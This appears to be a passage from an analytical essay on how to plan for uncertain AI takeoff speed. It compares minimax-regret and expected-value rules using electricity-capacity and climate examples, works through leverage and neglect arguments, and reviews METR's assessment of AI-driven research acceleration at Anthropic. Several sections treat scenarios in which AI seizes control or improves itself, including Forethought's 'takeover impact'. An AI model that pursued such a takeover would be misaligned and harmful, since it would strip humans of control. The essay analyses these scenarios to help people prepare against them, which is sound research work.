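Later defenders have specified which additional options can matter. According to an axiom discussed in *Maximin Safety* (2015), an option that is not strictly the best in any scenario cannot change how the others compare. A shop's decoy, an item worse than another in every respect, therefore can't sway a customer who uses minimax regret. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) adopts a version of the same axiom. On this view the crash programme is relevant, because it would be the best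 plan in a sudden takeoff and its result is the most the planner could have achieved in that scenario.

This explains when an added option can matter, but gives little reason to think it should. It is hard to see why a plan nobody adopts should affect the comparison between the sudden-takeoff plan and the mixed plan.

The rule's dependence on the list of options has no easy repair. Anderson and Zachary prove that, with at least three options, any continuous rule based on regrets that satisfies the independence principle is equivalent to minimising expected cost under some set of probabilities. A planner who wants to keep regret therefore has to accept this dependence or use probabilities. Savage's own condition is probably the best practical guide. Before the crash programme was added to the options, the rule guaranteed a regret of no more than 10. Now it guarantees no more than 40, which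 is too large to give the planner much reason to follow the rule.

### Extreme scenarios decide the result

Minimax regret is as sensitive to the list of scenarios as it is to the list of options. Zachary (2016), in *Least worst regret analysis for decision making under uncertainty*, proves this for decisions about a single quantity, such as how much capacity to build. If the cost curves are convex (roughly, bowl-shaped), two of the scenarios determine the answer. Changing the others makes no difference unless one of them becomes more extreme than those two. Anderson and Zachary extend the result to *n* quantities, for which at most *n* + 1 scenarios are enough to determine the answer.

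A choice between a few separate plans need not follow this theorem, but one extreme scenario can still determine the choice. Suppose the planner returns to the original three plans and adds a scenario in which takeoff lasts half a century. The sudden-takeoff plan scores 45 in this scenario, the gradual-takeoff plan 99 and the mixed plan 75, so their regrets are 54, 0 and 24. Their largest regrets across all scenarios are now 54, 20 and 24, and the planner switches to the gradual-takeoff plan. The planner would switch whether the chance of such a takeoff was one in three or one in a million, as long as the scenario was included.

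Savage gave an example of how strange it can be to ignore probabilities altogether. In the 1950s, he imagined an even-money bet that internal combustion engines in American cars would be obsolete by 1970. Because the stakes are equal, someone following the minimax regret rule would toss a coin to decide whether to take the bet. Savage expected his readers to think that betting against obsolescence was obviously sound.

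Leaving out probabilities does have an advantage for public bodies. Anderson and Zachary point out that an official whose decisions affect individual firms can follow a clear procedure and avoid any suspicion of favouritism. A minister could similarly avoid choosing between forecasters who disagree about takeoff speed. But someone still has to choose the scenarios, and that choice can influence the result as much as setting the probabilities would.

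### How bad is extinction?

The planner calculates regret by subtracting the value of one outcome from the value of another. Minimax regret, like expected value, therefore requires numbers that show how much better one outcome is than another, whereas maximin requires only a ranking.

The payoff table avoids the difficulty by treating every outcome as either a success or a failure. With only two outcomes, the planner can score one as 1 and the other as 0, a point that Savage credits to John von Neumann. The planner then needs to know only the chance of success.

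In reality, failure may be much worse in one kind of takeoff than in the other. Suppose that failure in a sudden takeoff means extinction, while failure in a gradual one leaves a damaged society that eventually recovers. A percentage point in the sudden-takeoff column then prevents more harm than one in the gradual-takeoff column. The mixed plan still has the smallest maximum regret unless the sudden-takeoff point is worth more than eight times as much, in which case the sudden-takeoff plan does. People who count only those now alive and people who also count all future generations could easily differ by more than a factor of eight on how much that point is worth.

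### Least worst regret in electricity planning

Planners have used minimax regret to decide on flood defences, waste management and where to put facilities. British electricity planners call it *least worst regret*. The system operator uses it to recommend how much generating capacity the country should pay for in advance, since too little risks power cuts and too much wastes money.

The operator's 2015 report considered five main scenarios and 14 variants for the winter of 2019–20, which differed in factors such as demand, weather and renewable supply. For each level of capacity, the analysts added the cost of the capacity, at £49,000 per megawatt per year, to the cost of the expected shortfall, at £17,000 per megawatt-hour. They then looked for the level whose largest regret was smallest. The report recommended 47.9 gigawatts (GW). Zachary repeated the analysis, allowing any level of capacity,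 and got 47.8 GW.

Two of the 19 scenarios alone determined this result, both of them minor variants, one with low demand and one with a cold winter. The result was still close to what expected-value planning would have recommended, which Zachary found to be 48.0 GW with equal probabilities for all 19 scenarios and 47.7 GW with equal probabilities for the five main ones. The two methods agreed because the scenarios were fairly evenly spaced between the extremes and had regret curves of much the same shape, so a planner with a less balanced list could not count on similar agreement.

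The operator has recently moved away from relying on the rule alone. In 2025 it added a safety margin to the least-worst-regret result. The Panel of Technical Experts (2025), which reviews the analysis for the government, supported this as an ad hoc measure. The operator added a margin again in 2026, and the Panel of Technical Experts (2026) accepted its target of 5.0 GW, including a 0.4 GW margin, for the auction one year ahead of delivery. The panel explained that the operator now covers more uncertainty with statistical simulations, which leaves fewer scenarios for the regret calculation. Without the margin, the target would have provided less security than ministers had accepted in the past. The panel expects the method to become fully probabilistic and wants clearer rules for setting such margins.

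The Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO) already weights its scenarios. For its 2026 plan, it consulted 25 energy-sector representatives about the likelihood of the main factors that will shape the transition to new energy sources (AEMO, 2025).

### Regret across 100 climate models

Climate policy is a problem more like takeoff, because economists disagree about how the system works as well as about particular numbers. In *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026) built 100 model structures by combining five projections of population, growth and emissions, two climate models, two assumptions about when removing carbon dioxide from the air becomes feasible, and five estimates of the damage from warming. They found the best policy for each structure, then tested all 100 policies in all 100 structures.

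The minimax-regret policy cuts net carbon dioxide emissions to zero by 2050. About 80% of the candidate policies take longer, and 30% don't reach zero until after 2100. Under the minimax-regret policy, peak warming averages 2.2°C across the structures and never exceeds 2.6°C. Across all combinations of policy and structure, peak warming averages 2.6°C and reaches 5°C in the worst case.

Cutting emissions too slowly can cause much more regret than cutting them too fast, so minimax regret does not lead to a compromise near the middle here. For errors of about 500 billion tonnes of carbon, emitting too much causes about four times as much regret on average as emitting too little, and the maximum regret is about fifteen times as great. Much of the difference comes from model structures in which warming permanently slows economic growth. If takeoff planning has a similar imbalance, minimax regret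 could favour a plan close to one extreme.

Rennels and colleagues also calculated the policy that maximises expected welfare when all 100 structures are equally likely. It reaches zero emissions nearly 30 years later than the minimax-regret policy, and they attribute the difference to the change of decision rule. But the options also differed, because the minimax-regret policy had to be one of the 100 candidates, while the expected-welfare policy could follow any feasible path.

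Another of their results allows a fairer comparison. The candidate with the lowest average regret also reaches zero emissions in 2050 and is nearly identical to the minimax-regret policy until then. Average regret is a fixed number minus average welfare, so an expected-value planner with equal probabilities would choose the same candidate. The two rules therefore lead to almost the same policy until 2050 when applied to the same list of options, and much of the 30-year gap seems to come from which options are on the list. All the policies are also fixed at the start, whereas real governments can change course as they learn.

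### What takeoff planning lacks

The operator's analysts have 34 years of weather records and past demand data. They have official prices for both kinds of mistake, although the panel thinks these prices need updating after more than ten years. The law sets a reliability standard of three hours of expected shortfall a year. The operator repeats the exercise every year and buys capacity first four years ahead and then one year ahead, so it can correct some of its errors. Climate economists agree less and have fewer chances to correct mistakes, but they can at least start from published models, many of them fitted to observations.

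Takeoff planners have no earlier takeoffs to learn from and no agreed figures for the harm of each kind of failure. They would have to estimate every payoff by judgement, including those in the extreme scenarios, where experience helps least and minimax regret is most sensitive to the estimates. A regret table can still show them how much each plan would give up in each scenario. But if a small change to the list of plans or scenarios changes which plan minimax regret selects, they have little reason to follow the rule.

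## Formal theory: expected value, neglect and leverage

Expected-value planners do not have this problem. Adding a plan that they would never choose cannot change how they rank the others, and an extreme scenario influences them only in proportion to its probability. In exchange, they have to put a number on the chance of a sudden takeoff. If that number is *p*, the plans in the payoff table have these expected values:

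| Plan | Expected value | Best when *p* is |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual-takeoff plan | 90 − 80*p* | below 40% |
| Mixed plan | 80 − 55*p* | between 40% and about 86% |
| Sudden-takeoff plan | 50 − 20*p* | above about 86% |

A rough probability estimate is often enough. Between 30% and 50%, the gradual-takeoff and mixed plans are within 2.5 points of each other, so picking the wrong one loses very little. Only someone nearly certain of a sudden takeoff would choose the plan designed for it.

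But the table compares complete plans, as if one planner controlled everything. Researchers and funders each add a little to what others are doing or will do later, so they need to know where their addition would help most. Expected value can then favour work on sudden takeoff even if a sudden takeoff is very unlikely.

### Why early work may matter most in a sudden takeoff

Cotton-Barratt and Ord made this argument in 2014. They thought that in a gradual takeoff, support for safety work might grow to match or exceed support for work on climate change, so the work of researchers active in 2014 would be a small fraction of the total. In a sudden takeoff, there would be no time for support to grow, and the world would have to rely mostly on existing work. They concluded that safety researchers should generally concentrate on sudden takeoffs as a hedge, while anyone able to influence the speed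 should push for a gradual one.

The strength of the argument depends on how quickly extra work loses value as the total grows. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, assumes that the chance of solving a problem of unknown difficulty rises roughly with the logarithm of the effort. In a separate essay, Cotton-Barratt derives this from ignorance. Suppose a solution would take somewhere between 1,000 and 1,000,000 researcher-years, and nobody has any better idea than that. The range contains three tenfold steps, and it is natural to think the answer equally likely to lie in each. The chance of having solved the problem is then one in three after 10,000 researcher-years and two in three after 100,000. In general, if *a* and *b* are the bottom and top of the range, the chance of success after *x* researcher-years is

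ln(*x*/*a*) ÷ ln(*b*/*a*).

Each doubling of effort adds the same amount, about ten percentage points in this example. One more researcher-year adds 1 ÷ (*x* ln(*b*/*a*)), which is inversely proportional to the total effort *x*. It adds about 0.003 percentage points if the total is 5,000 researcher-years, and a hundredth of that if the total is 500,000.

*Leverage* is how much a given effort would improve the outcome if a particular scenario came about. The expected value of the effort is its leverage multiplied by the scenario's probability. With logarithmic returns, an extra unit of effort is therefore worth the scenario's probability divided by the total effort one already expects there, times a constant. Let *S* be the effort expected in a sudden takeoff and *G* the effort expected in a gradual one. If the constant is the same for both, the next unit should go to sudden takeoff when

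*p* ÷ (1 − *p*) > *S* ÷ *G*.

If a gradual takeoff would draw 100 times as much effort as a sudden one, sudden takeoff deserves priority once its probability passes about 1%. If that probability is 10%, an extra unit of work on sudden takeoff is worth about 11 times as much as one on gradual takeoff. If a gradual takeoff would draw only ten times as much effort, the threshold is about 9%.

AI safety contains many problems, and Cotton-Barratt argues that returns are often roughly logarithmic for whole fields too. Suppose researchers solve the easiest problems first, and each order of magnitude of difficulty contains about the same number of problems. Each batch then takes ten times as much work as the one before and brings the same benefit. The pattern does not depend much on the order of work. In one simulation, researchers worked at once on 100 problems, each 5% harder than the last, and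 extra effort was worth about a quarter as much after 1,000 units of effort as after 200. With exactly logarithmic returns, it would have been worth a fifth as much. The approximation is worst near the beginning and end of a field, and it fails if one discovery matters far more than all the others. Either limitation could well apply to AI safety.

### What could raise the threshold

The most important reply is that the 1% threshold assumes equal tractability, meaning that doubling the effort would help equally in both kinds of takeoff. But there may be very little anyone can do about a sudden takeoff. If the same proportional increase in effort helps only a hundredth as much in a sudden takeoff, this cancels the advantage of neglect and the threshold rises to 50%.

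A factor of 100 is large, however. In a 2015 paper, Cotton-Barratt considers how much the returns could vary between two problems because of different beliefs about their difficulty. If someone thinks one problem's difficulty could lie anywhere within six orders of magnitude and the other's anywhere within three, the returns differ by only a factor of two. To reach 100, a critic has to believe something stronger, such as a 99% chance that no work done beforehand would make any difference in a sudden takeoff. A critic who puts that chance at 90% gets a threshold of only about 9%.

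Returns may also diminish more slowly than a logarithm implies. According to *Pareto-Distributed Opportunities Imply Isoelastic Utility*, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy assumes logarithmic returns by default, but in 2021 it modelled the value of an extra dollar to the charity evaluator GiveWell as inversely proportional to total spending to the power 0.375. On that curve, 100 times as much effort makes an extra unit only 5.6 times less valuable, and the threshold becomes 15%. GiveWell's opportunities have little in common with AI safety, so this only illustrates how much the threshold depends on the shape of the curve.

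In some work, each additional unit of effort achieves more than the last. *Increasing returns to effort are common* gives the example of a winner-takes-all competition, where doing half as well as the other contestants earns nothing. If safety work for a sudden takeoff is like this, a small programme could be useless and only a large one worth having.

Early work can also attract later work. In a second model in Cotton-Barratt's paper, newcomers join in proportion to the work that already exists, so raising today's total by 1% also raises the eventual total by 1%. With logarithmic returns, that 1% is worth the same whether the eventual total is small or large. Applied to takeoff, this model removes the advantage of neglect, so sudden takeoff deserves priority only if it is more likely than not. The model suits recruitment, teaching and founding a field better than solving a technical problem.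 Cotton-Barratt expects the truth to lie between the two models.

| Assumptions | Probability at which sudden takeoff deserves the next unit of effort |
|---|---|
| 100 times as much effort if gradual, logarithmic returns | 1% |
| 10 times as much effort if gradual, logarithmic returns | 9% |
| 100 times as much effort if gradual, returns as in the GiveWell model | 15% |
| 100 times as much effort if gradual, proportional increases help a hundredth as much if sudden | 50% |
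| Early work attracts later work in proportion | 50% |

Someone who gives a sudden takeoff a 20% chance would work on that scenario under the assumptions in the first three rows and on gradual takeoff under those in the last two. People who agree about the forecasts can therefore disagree about which scenario to work on, mainly because they disagree about how much anyone could achieve in a sudden takeoff.

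### Different takeoffs need different work

A single total for a gradual takeoff doesn't show how widely the problems differ. Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work* that if takeoff is sudden, the danger would never look much more obvious beforehand than it does now. People worried about extinction would therefore do most of the alignment research that ever happens, and their job would be to solve the technical problem.

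In a gradual takeoff, weaker systems would show many of the problems of stronger ones first, and companies would work on them for commercial reasons. Early researchers would in effect be collaborating with a much larger group of later ones, who might not be cautious enough or plan far enough ahead. To be useful, the early researchers would have to predict which problems the later group would overlook, which requires judgement about people as well as technology. Shlegeris came to think, for instance, that developers would obviously use their existing AI systems to help check the answers of new ones, whether or not safety researchers had proposed it.

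This complicates the hundredfold comparison. Later researchers may spend 100 times as much on the obvious problems and hardly anything on an obscure one, in which case early work on the obscure one has high leverage even if takeoff is gradual. Adding people also can't speed up some research. If a solution needs eleven years of sequential steps and takeoff lasts ten, somebody has to start before takeoff. Cotton-Barratt and Ord accepted that doing work in sequence has benefits, but expected the quantity of later work to outweigh them.

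Plans also have to suit the world they will be used in. *Arguments about fast takeoff* contrasts strategists who picture a world already transformed by weaker AI with those who picture one much like today's, except that somebody is about to gain a decisive advantage. An emergency plan that relies on today's companies and officials might work if the world has changed little, but be irrelevant if weaker AI has already transformed it.

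Cotton-Barratt and Ord give an example of how assuming a sudden takeoff can mislead planners. An AI that copied the structure of the brain would probably be hard to understand and control, so anyone who assumes a sudden takeoff should oppose building one. But it might also be harder for such an AI to improve itself, which would make a sudden takeoff less likely. They thought technical researchers could reasonably assume a sudden takeoff, while people choosing the overall strategy should not, because their decisions may change its probability. Even drawing attention to self-improving AI could encourage somebody to build it.

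### Planning for the worlds in which one's actions matter

Neglect is one reason effort might matter more in some scenarios than in others. The general principle is to give little weight to scenarios that will go well anyway and to those that will go badly whatever anyone does.

*Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* applies this to trial and error, which is how engineers solve most problems. If trial and error works for AI alignment, humanity probably survives. People who want to reduce the risk of extinction should therefore generally work on the cases in which it fails. It could fail in a sudden takeoff, since there may be no time for a second attempt.

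In *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now*, the economist Robin Hanson (2017) uses similar reasoning to argue for doing less. He compares AI systems to companies and governments, many of which are already more powerful than any individual. Their owners have good reason to keep them under control, and when they fail, society can usually rely on law, competition, social norms and politics. These defences might not work against "foom", a scenario in which one small team's AI becomes more powerful than the rest of the world combined within hours to months. Hanson considers that scenario the main reason for society as a whole to worry about AI now, but thinks it unlikely, so he sees much less value in working on the problem early.

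Hanson's scenario is narrower than a sudden takeoff, because many competing companies could also go through a sudden takeoff together. His argument also concerns how much effort AI safety deserves compared with everything else, while the thresholds above only help people divide effort within AI safety. If early work is useful mainly in a sudden takeoff, a low probability of one can be a reason to have fewer safety researchers, even if sudden takeoff is still the best thing for them to work on.

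The same principle can favour planning for gradual takeoff. When someone in an online forum complained that strategists were avoiding sudden takeoff because they thought it hopeless, another participant replied with an example in which a gradual takeoff has an 80% chance and a sudden one a 20% chance. One strategy works half the time if takeoff is gradual and never if it is sudden. The other works 5% of the time in either case. Choosing the first means giving up on a sudden takeoff, but it gives a 40% chance of survival, compared with 5% for the second. With those success rates, the second strategy would be better only if the probability of a sudden takeoff were above 90%.

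A contributor to the discussion of *You're allowed to care about things besides AI safety* takes a similar view, calling worlds "pretty doomed" if they have short timelines, a sudden takeoff and AI that isn't aligned by default. The contributor recommends spreading bets across other possible worlds as well.

This resembles the argument from the logistic curve, on which a little extra progress helps most when the chance of success is near 50%. A reply under Cotton-Barratt and Ord's essay points out that this conclusion depends on how effort is scaled. If the curve is S-shaped only when effort is plotted on a logarithmic scale, extra work probably does more good towards the left of the curve than in the middle. Suppose that doubling the total effort doubles the odds of success. An extra researcher-year is then worth about four times as much when the chance is 1% as when it is 50%, because less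 work has already been done. A low chance of success is therefore a poor reason by itself to abandon a scenario. Planners also need to know whether the chance is low because little work has been done or because more work wouldn't help.

### What the same reasoning implies about timelines

Most published estimates of leverage concern timelines, not takeoff speed. Cotton-Barratt's 2015 paper compared AI arriving within 20 years with AI arriving in the 50 years after that, using figures from researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Their median estimates were that early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as late arrival, that current work would be 1.5 times as relevant to early arrival, and that late arrival would receive ten times as much work in total. Multiplying these gives 3.3, so direct work on early arrival came out about three times as valuable as direct work on late arrival.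 Work that mainly attracts more work came out about 50% more valuable when aimed at late arrival.

The estimates of how much more work the late scenario would receive ranged from 1.4 to 30 times, with a median of ten. Cotton-Barratt warned that replacing one person's figures with another's could reverse the conclusion. The median is far below the hundredfold increase that Cotton-Barratt and Ord thought possible in a gradual takeoff, although the two figures measure different things.

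Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) considers three dates for the full automation of AI research: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. People often argue that the earliest date offers the most leverage because it is the most neglected and the most dangerous. Forethought replies that they should also consider how good the future would be if they succeeded, and separates two kinds of impact:

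- *Takeover impact* is the reduction in the risk that AI seizes control, multiplied by the value of a future in which it does not.
- *Trajectory impact* is the improvement in the value of such a future, for example by preventing a coup with AI's help, multiplied by the chance that AI does not seize control.

The newsletter version, Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?*, includes a rough calculation. Two people separately estimated the chances of avoiding extreme concentration of power, avoiding other catastrophes, giving influence to people with good enough values, and avoiding later failures of moral reflection or bargaining. They multiplied these chances to estimate how good the future would be. One got 0.21 for 2027 and 0.27 for 2035, and the other got 0.044 and 0.068. Their values for 2035 were 29% and 54% higher, which Forethought rounds to 30 to 50%. The 2027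 scenario scores lower mainly because power is more likely to end up in very few hands. The 2045 scenario also scores lower than the 2035 one, mainly because authoritarian governments would probably have more influence.

Someone who could reduce takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would therefore need to reduce it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario to do as much good. Forethought thinks that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once may well meet this condition, and should focus on the early scenario. Funders probably don't meet it, because new projects could not absorb tens of billions of dollars by 2027. Forethought advises them to aim nearer 2035, when there may also be time to pay for large numbers of human-level AI researchers. It tentatively advises people working on trajectory impact to aim for 2045, because their work matters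 only if AI does not take over, which Forethought thinks is more likely on longer timelines.

The estimators had little confidence in their figures. They wrote that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have put the early scenario first. They were more confident in the conceptual point that reducing a risk is worth more if the future it protects is likely to be good.

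The 30 to 50% figure doesn't apply directly to takeoff speed, because Forethought's scenarios vary both when takeoff happens and how fast it is. Forethought expects a later takeoff to be slower, partly because software improvements, the fastest route to an intelligence explosion, are also likely to be automated first. Still, if success in a gradual takeoff were worth 40% more than success in a sudden one, the probability of a sudden takeoff at which the mixed plan in the payoff table becomes the best would rise from 40% to 48%, and the probability at which the sudden-takeoff plan does would rise from 86% to 89%. The 1% threshold would rise to only about 1.4%. Uncertainty about tractability matters far more, because it can move that threshold to 50%.

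### Hedging and betting

*Hedging* against a scenario means giving it somewhat more effort than its probability alone would justify, because one is least prepared for it. In *Broad Timelines*, also from Forethought, Ord recommends that governments, academics and civil society hedge against transformative AI coming soon, because he thinks they do too little about that possibility. Ministers who hear that experts disagree may be tempted to adopt whichever date suits them. Ord compares them to a mayor who learns that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. Waiting for certainty is no better, since certainty will probably come too late for anything except crude emergency measures.

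Ord has the opposite worry about people who already work on AI risk. In January 2026, in the forum thread *Propose a debate topic*, he described their focus on early arrival as more "a full-on bet" than a hedge. By March he wrote more cautiously, in *Broad Timelines*, that there was a risk of this but that it was hard to know what everybody was working on.

How a planner should divide effort depends on what other people are working on. Suppose a planner has 100 units of effort, returns are logarithmic, and a sudden takeoff has a 10% chance. If nobody else will do anything, the best division is 10 units for sudden takeoff and 90 for gradual, in line with the probabilities. If other people will add 500 units in a gradual takeoff, the best division is 60 for sudden and 40 for gradual. If they will add 900 or more, all 100 units should go to sudden takeoff. But if other people have also put 100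 units into preparing for a sudden takeoff, and the gradual case will still get 500, the planner should put everything into the gradual case. The argument from neglect is about where the next unit of effort should go, so it weakens as people work on the neglected case.

Ord also argues that people undervalue projects that take years. He estimates about a one-in-five chance that transformative AI arrives within the five years a book takes, so a new book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. Direct work on safety is also more neglected now than it will be later, which can matter more than the chance of finishing too late. Taking both into account, Ord guesses that someone's best option remains the best about half the time if it takes five to ten years to pay off, since the best option is often several times better than the next.

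In a comment on the Forethought essay, Greenblatt agreed with much of this but thought most people should still focus on short timelines. Greenblatt considers early arrival fairly likely and thinks useful work is easier to design for a world that has changed less. Work aimed at short timelines also tends to remain useful if AI takes longer, while work aimed at long timelines transfers less well to short ones.

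Preparations differ in how much their value depends on takeoff speed. Secure storage for model weights would help in either kind of takeoff, so a planner can count its value in both. The value of a team that exists only to respond within 48 hours comes almost entirely from the chance of a sudden takeoff.

### Tiny probabilities of enormous losses

In expected-value planning, a tiny probability of an enormous loss can outweigh everything else, a weakness philosophers call *fanaticism*. The payoff table doesn't show this because its payoffs are capped at 100, so a scenario with one chance in a million can change a plan's expected value by at most 0.0001 points.

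When the possible loss is very large, an expected-value planner's decision can depend on the difference between two probabilities that nobody can tell apart. Suppose extinction would prevent the lives of 10<sup>16</sup> future people, and a takeoff lasting a single night has one chance in a billion of causing it. Removing that risk would save ten million lives in expectation, so the planner should prefer it to a programme that is certain to save a million people alive today. If the chance is instead one in a trillion, removing the risk would save only 10,000 lives in expectation, and the planner should choose the programme.

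The formula for neglect can make this worse because it divides a scenario's probability by the effort expected there. If almost nobody is working on an absurd scenario, the next unit of effort can look enormously valuable. Cotton-Barratt's model does not support applying the formula this way, because returns are logarithmic only above the minimum effort at which a solution becomes plausible, and one person studying an overnight takeoff is probably far below that minimum.

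Planners could ignore all probabilities below some cutoff, but the cutoff would be arbitrary, and they could end up ignoring a serious risk by dividing it into parts that each fall below the cutoff. A 1% risk, for example, can be divided into 10,000 risks of one in a million. They could instead limit how much any loss can count, but they would then treat some losses as no worse than others many times smaller. It also helps to question the enormous estimates of how many future people there are to protect. Someone who thinks humanity faces a 20% risk of extinction in every century should expect it to last only about four more centuries after this one, which makes the number of future people far smaller.

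None of this gives planners a reason to ignore a sudden takeoff if its probability is 5 or 10%. People insure their houses against less likely events. In the earlier example, with 5,000 researcher-years of work and a 10% chance of a sudden takeoff, one more researcher-year still has only about one chance in 345,000 of deciding the outcome. But thousands of researchers together could make a real difference to a danger that probable, whereas thousands of people preparing for a one-in-a-billion scenario would almost certainly be wasting their time.

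## Forecasts and measurements: can takeoff speed be given a probability?

Planning rules that ignore probabilities are easiest to defend when nobody has probabilities worth using. For years, that was roughly the case for takeoff speed. Outsiders could test the models that AI companies released, but could only guess how much AI was speeding up research inside the companies. In autumn 2026, a team from METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic trying to find out.

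### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) compares how fast Anthropic's models have improved since October 2025 with how fast they improved from March 2024 until then. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training, headcount and AI use. They took no payment from Anthropic and did not try the unreleased models.

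Their main public measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), gives the yearly gain as about 15 points before October 2025 and about 29 since. METR puts the ratio of the later rate to the earlier one at 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but that interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under other assumptions about the distribution of task difficulty, the ratio ranges from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well.

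The ratio falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated how good its models were, which would exaggerate the later rise. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. The unreleased models make a lasting change more plausible.

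Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. They were confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain it, but thought factors other than AI had probably mattered in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher told them that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest reason for the speed-up.

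Readers can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, still considers the central finding significant, partly because METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic also removed details of the bottlenecks, so the public can't verify METR's finding on the point that matters most for takeoff speed.

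Anthropic's own figures were similar. In August it reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. METR calculated from the private version of the same report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of progress that is plausibly due to AI. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thinks it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

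### How much faster do researchers work?

The companies also report how far they have automated their own research. Anthropic calculates that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In informal emoji polls in October, its staff said on average that AI made them about 12 times faster. METR treated those polls as very loose evidence. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size, framing and coarse answer options.

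A figure like 12 is easier to reconcile with a doubling of progress than it seems. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from the doubling to the speed-up in labour it would require. Progress comes from both larger training runs and better algorithms, and according to METR, the training runs are not growing any faster than before. If better algorithms used to supply half of all progress, they would therefore have to improve three times as fast to double the total, or two and a half times as fast if they used to supply two thirds.

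Researchers need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, progress in algorithms grows with the square root of labour, so researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast to make algorithms improve two to three times as fast. Ideas also get harder to find, so Cotra estimates that the speed-up needed today is about tenfold, equivalent to each researcher doing ten days' work in one.

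Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, runs a similar calculation in the other direction. Tadepalli had written an explainer that largely confirmed METR's findings, but then had second thoughts. If AI made each researcher seven times faster, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its computing power for experiments, to giving up frontier models. Tadepalli doubts that Anthropic's researchers would agree.

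OpenAI asked its own researchers how much they would give up to keep using frontier AI instead of the older GPT-5.2. The median answer was 40% of the team's headcount, or 30% of its computing power. Tadepalli calculates that these answers imply a labour speed-up of about 1.3 times, which would raise the overall pace of research by only 10 to 12%. This probably understates AI's total contribution, since GPT-5.2 already helped researchers somewhat. Tadepalli also expects the true figure to be higher, though not by much.

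Most of Anthropic's acceleration would then need another explanation, and Tadepalli suggests computing power for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in computing power for training, which is separate from computing power for experiments. If the latter had grown at twice its usual rate, that alone would multiply overall progress by about 1.24. A company whose researchers have become more productive also has good reason to give them more chips, so productivity and computing power would tend to rise together, and their effects would be hard to separate afterwards.

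Cotra and Tadepalli therefore disagree mainly about which number to trust. Cotra starts from the measured acceleration and infers an enormous speed-up in labour, while Tadepalli finds that speed-up unbelievable and infers that AI explains less of the acceleration. The public evidence can't settle this, because it shows that Anthropic's pace has probably increased but is much weaker on the cause. Future progress depends on that cause. More chips for experiments speed up progress only for as long as the company can keep buying them at the new rate, whereas if AI labour is responsible, each better model also speeds up work on its successor.

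Google DeepMind's recent recovery is some evidence against a strong loop of that kind. Tadepalli had expected better internal models to keep OpenAI and Anthropic ahead of it. Google DeepMind's newest models then did very well on public benchmarks, and its reported automation of research looks closer to OpenAI's than to what METR describes at Anthropic. It may still be behind on internal models.

### Tests on public models

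Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) fitted straight lines and accelerating curves to four measures of AI capability, then compared how well each predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Epoch AI attributes the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. People can invent better training methods without help from AI, so this kind of acceleration doesn't necessarily mean that a feedback loop has begun.

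METR also tests public models, and it updated those results two weeks after the Anthropic assessment. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, find that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. METR's best-known measure is the *time horizon*, the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long the task would take a person. In the original version, the time horizon doubled every four months. The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones.

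The gains continue on tasks where a computer can check the answer. Models do worse on work that calls for judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which cites a report in *MIT Technology Review*. When METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff found none of the evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing what to research next also calls for judgement, and companies find it hard to train models to do this because success is vague or takes a long time to confirm.

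### From measurements to dates

The AI Futures Project turns such measurements into forecasts. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain a simple version based on *uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up programming. They assume that uplift minus one, the part that AI adds, grows exponentially. In August, Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2 and that the added part was doubling every five months. He thought uplift would have to reach 20 for an *automated coder*, an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human programmers.

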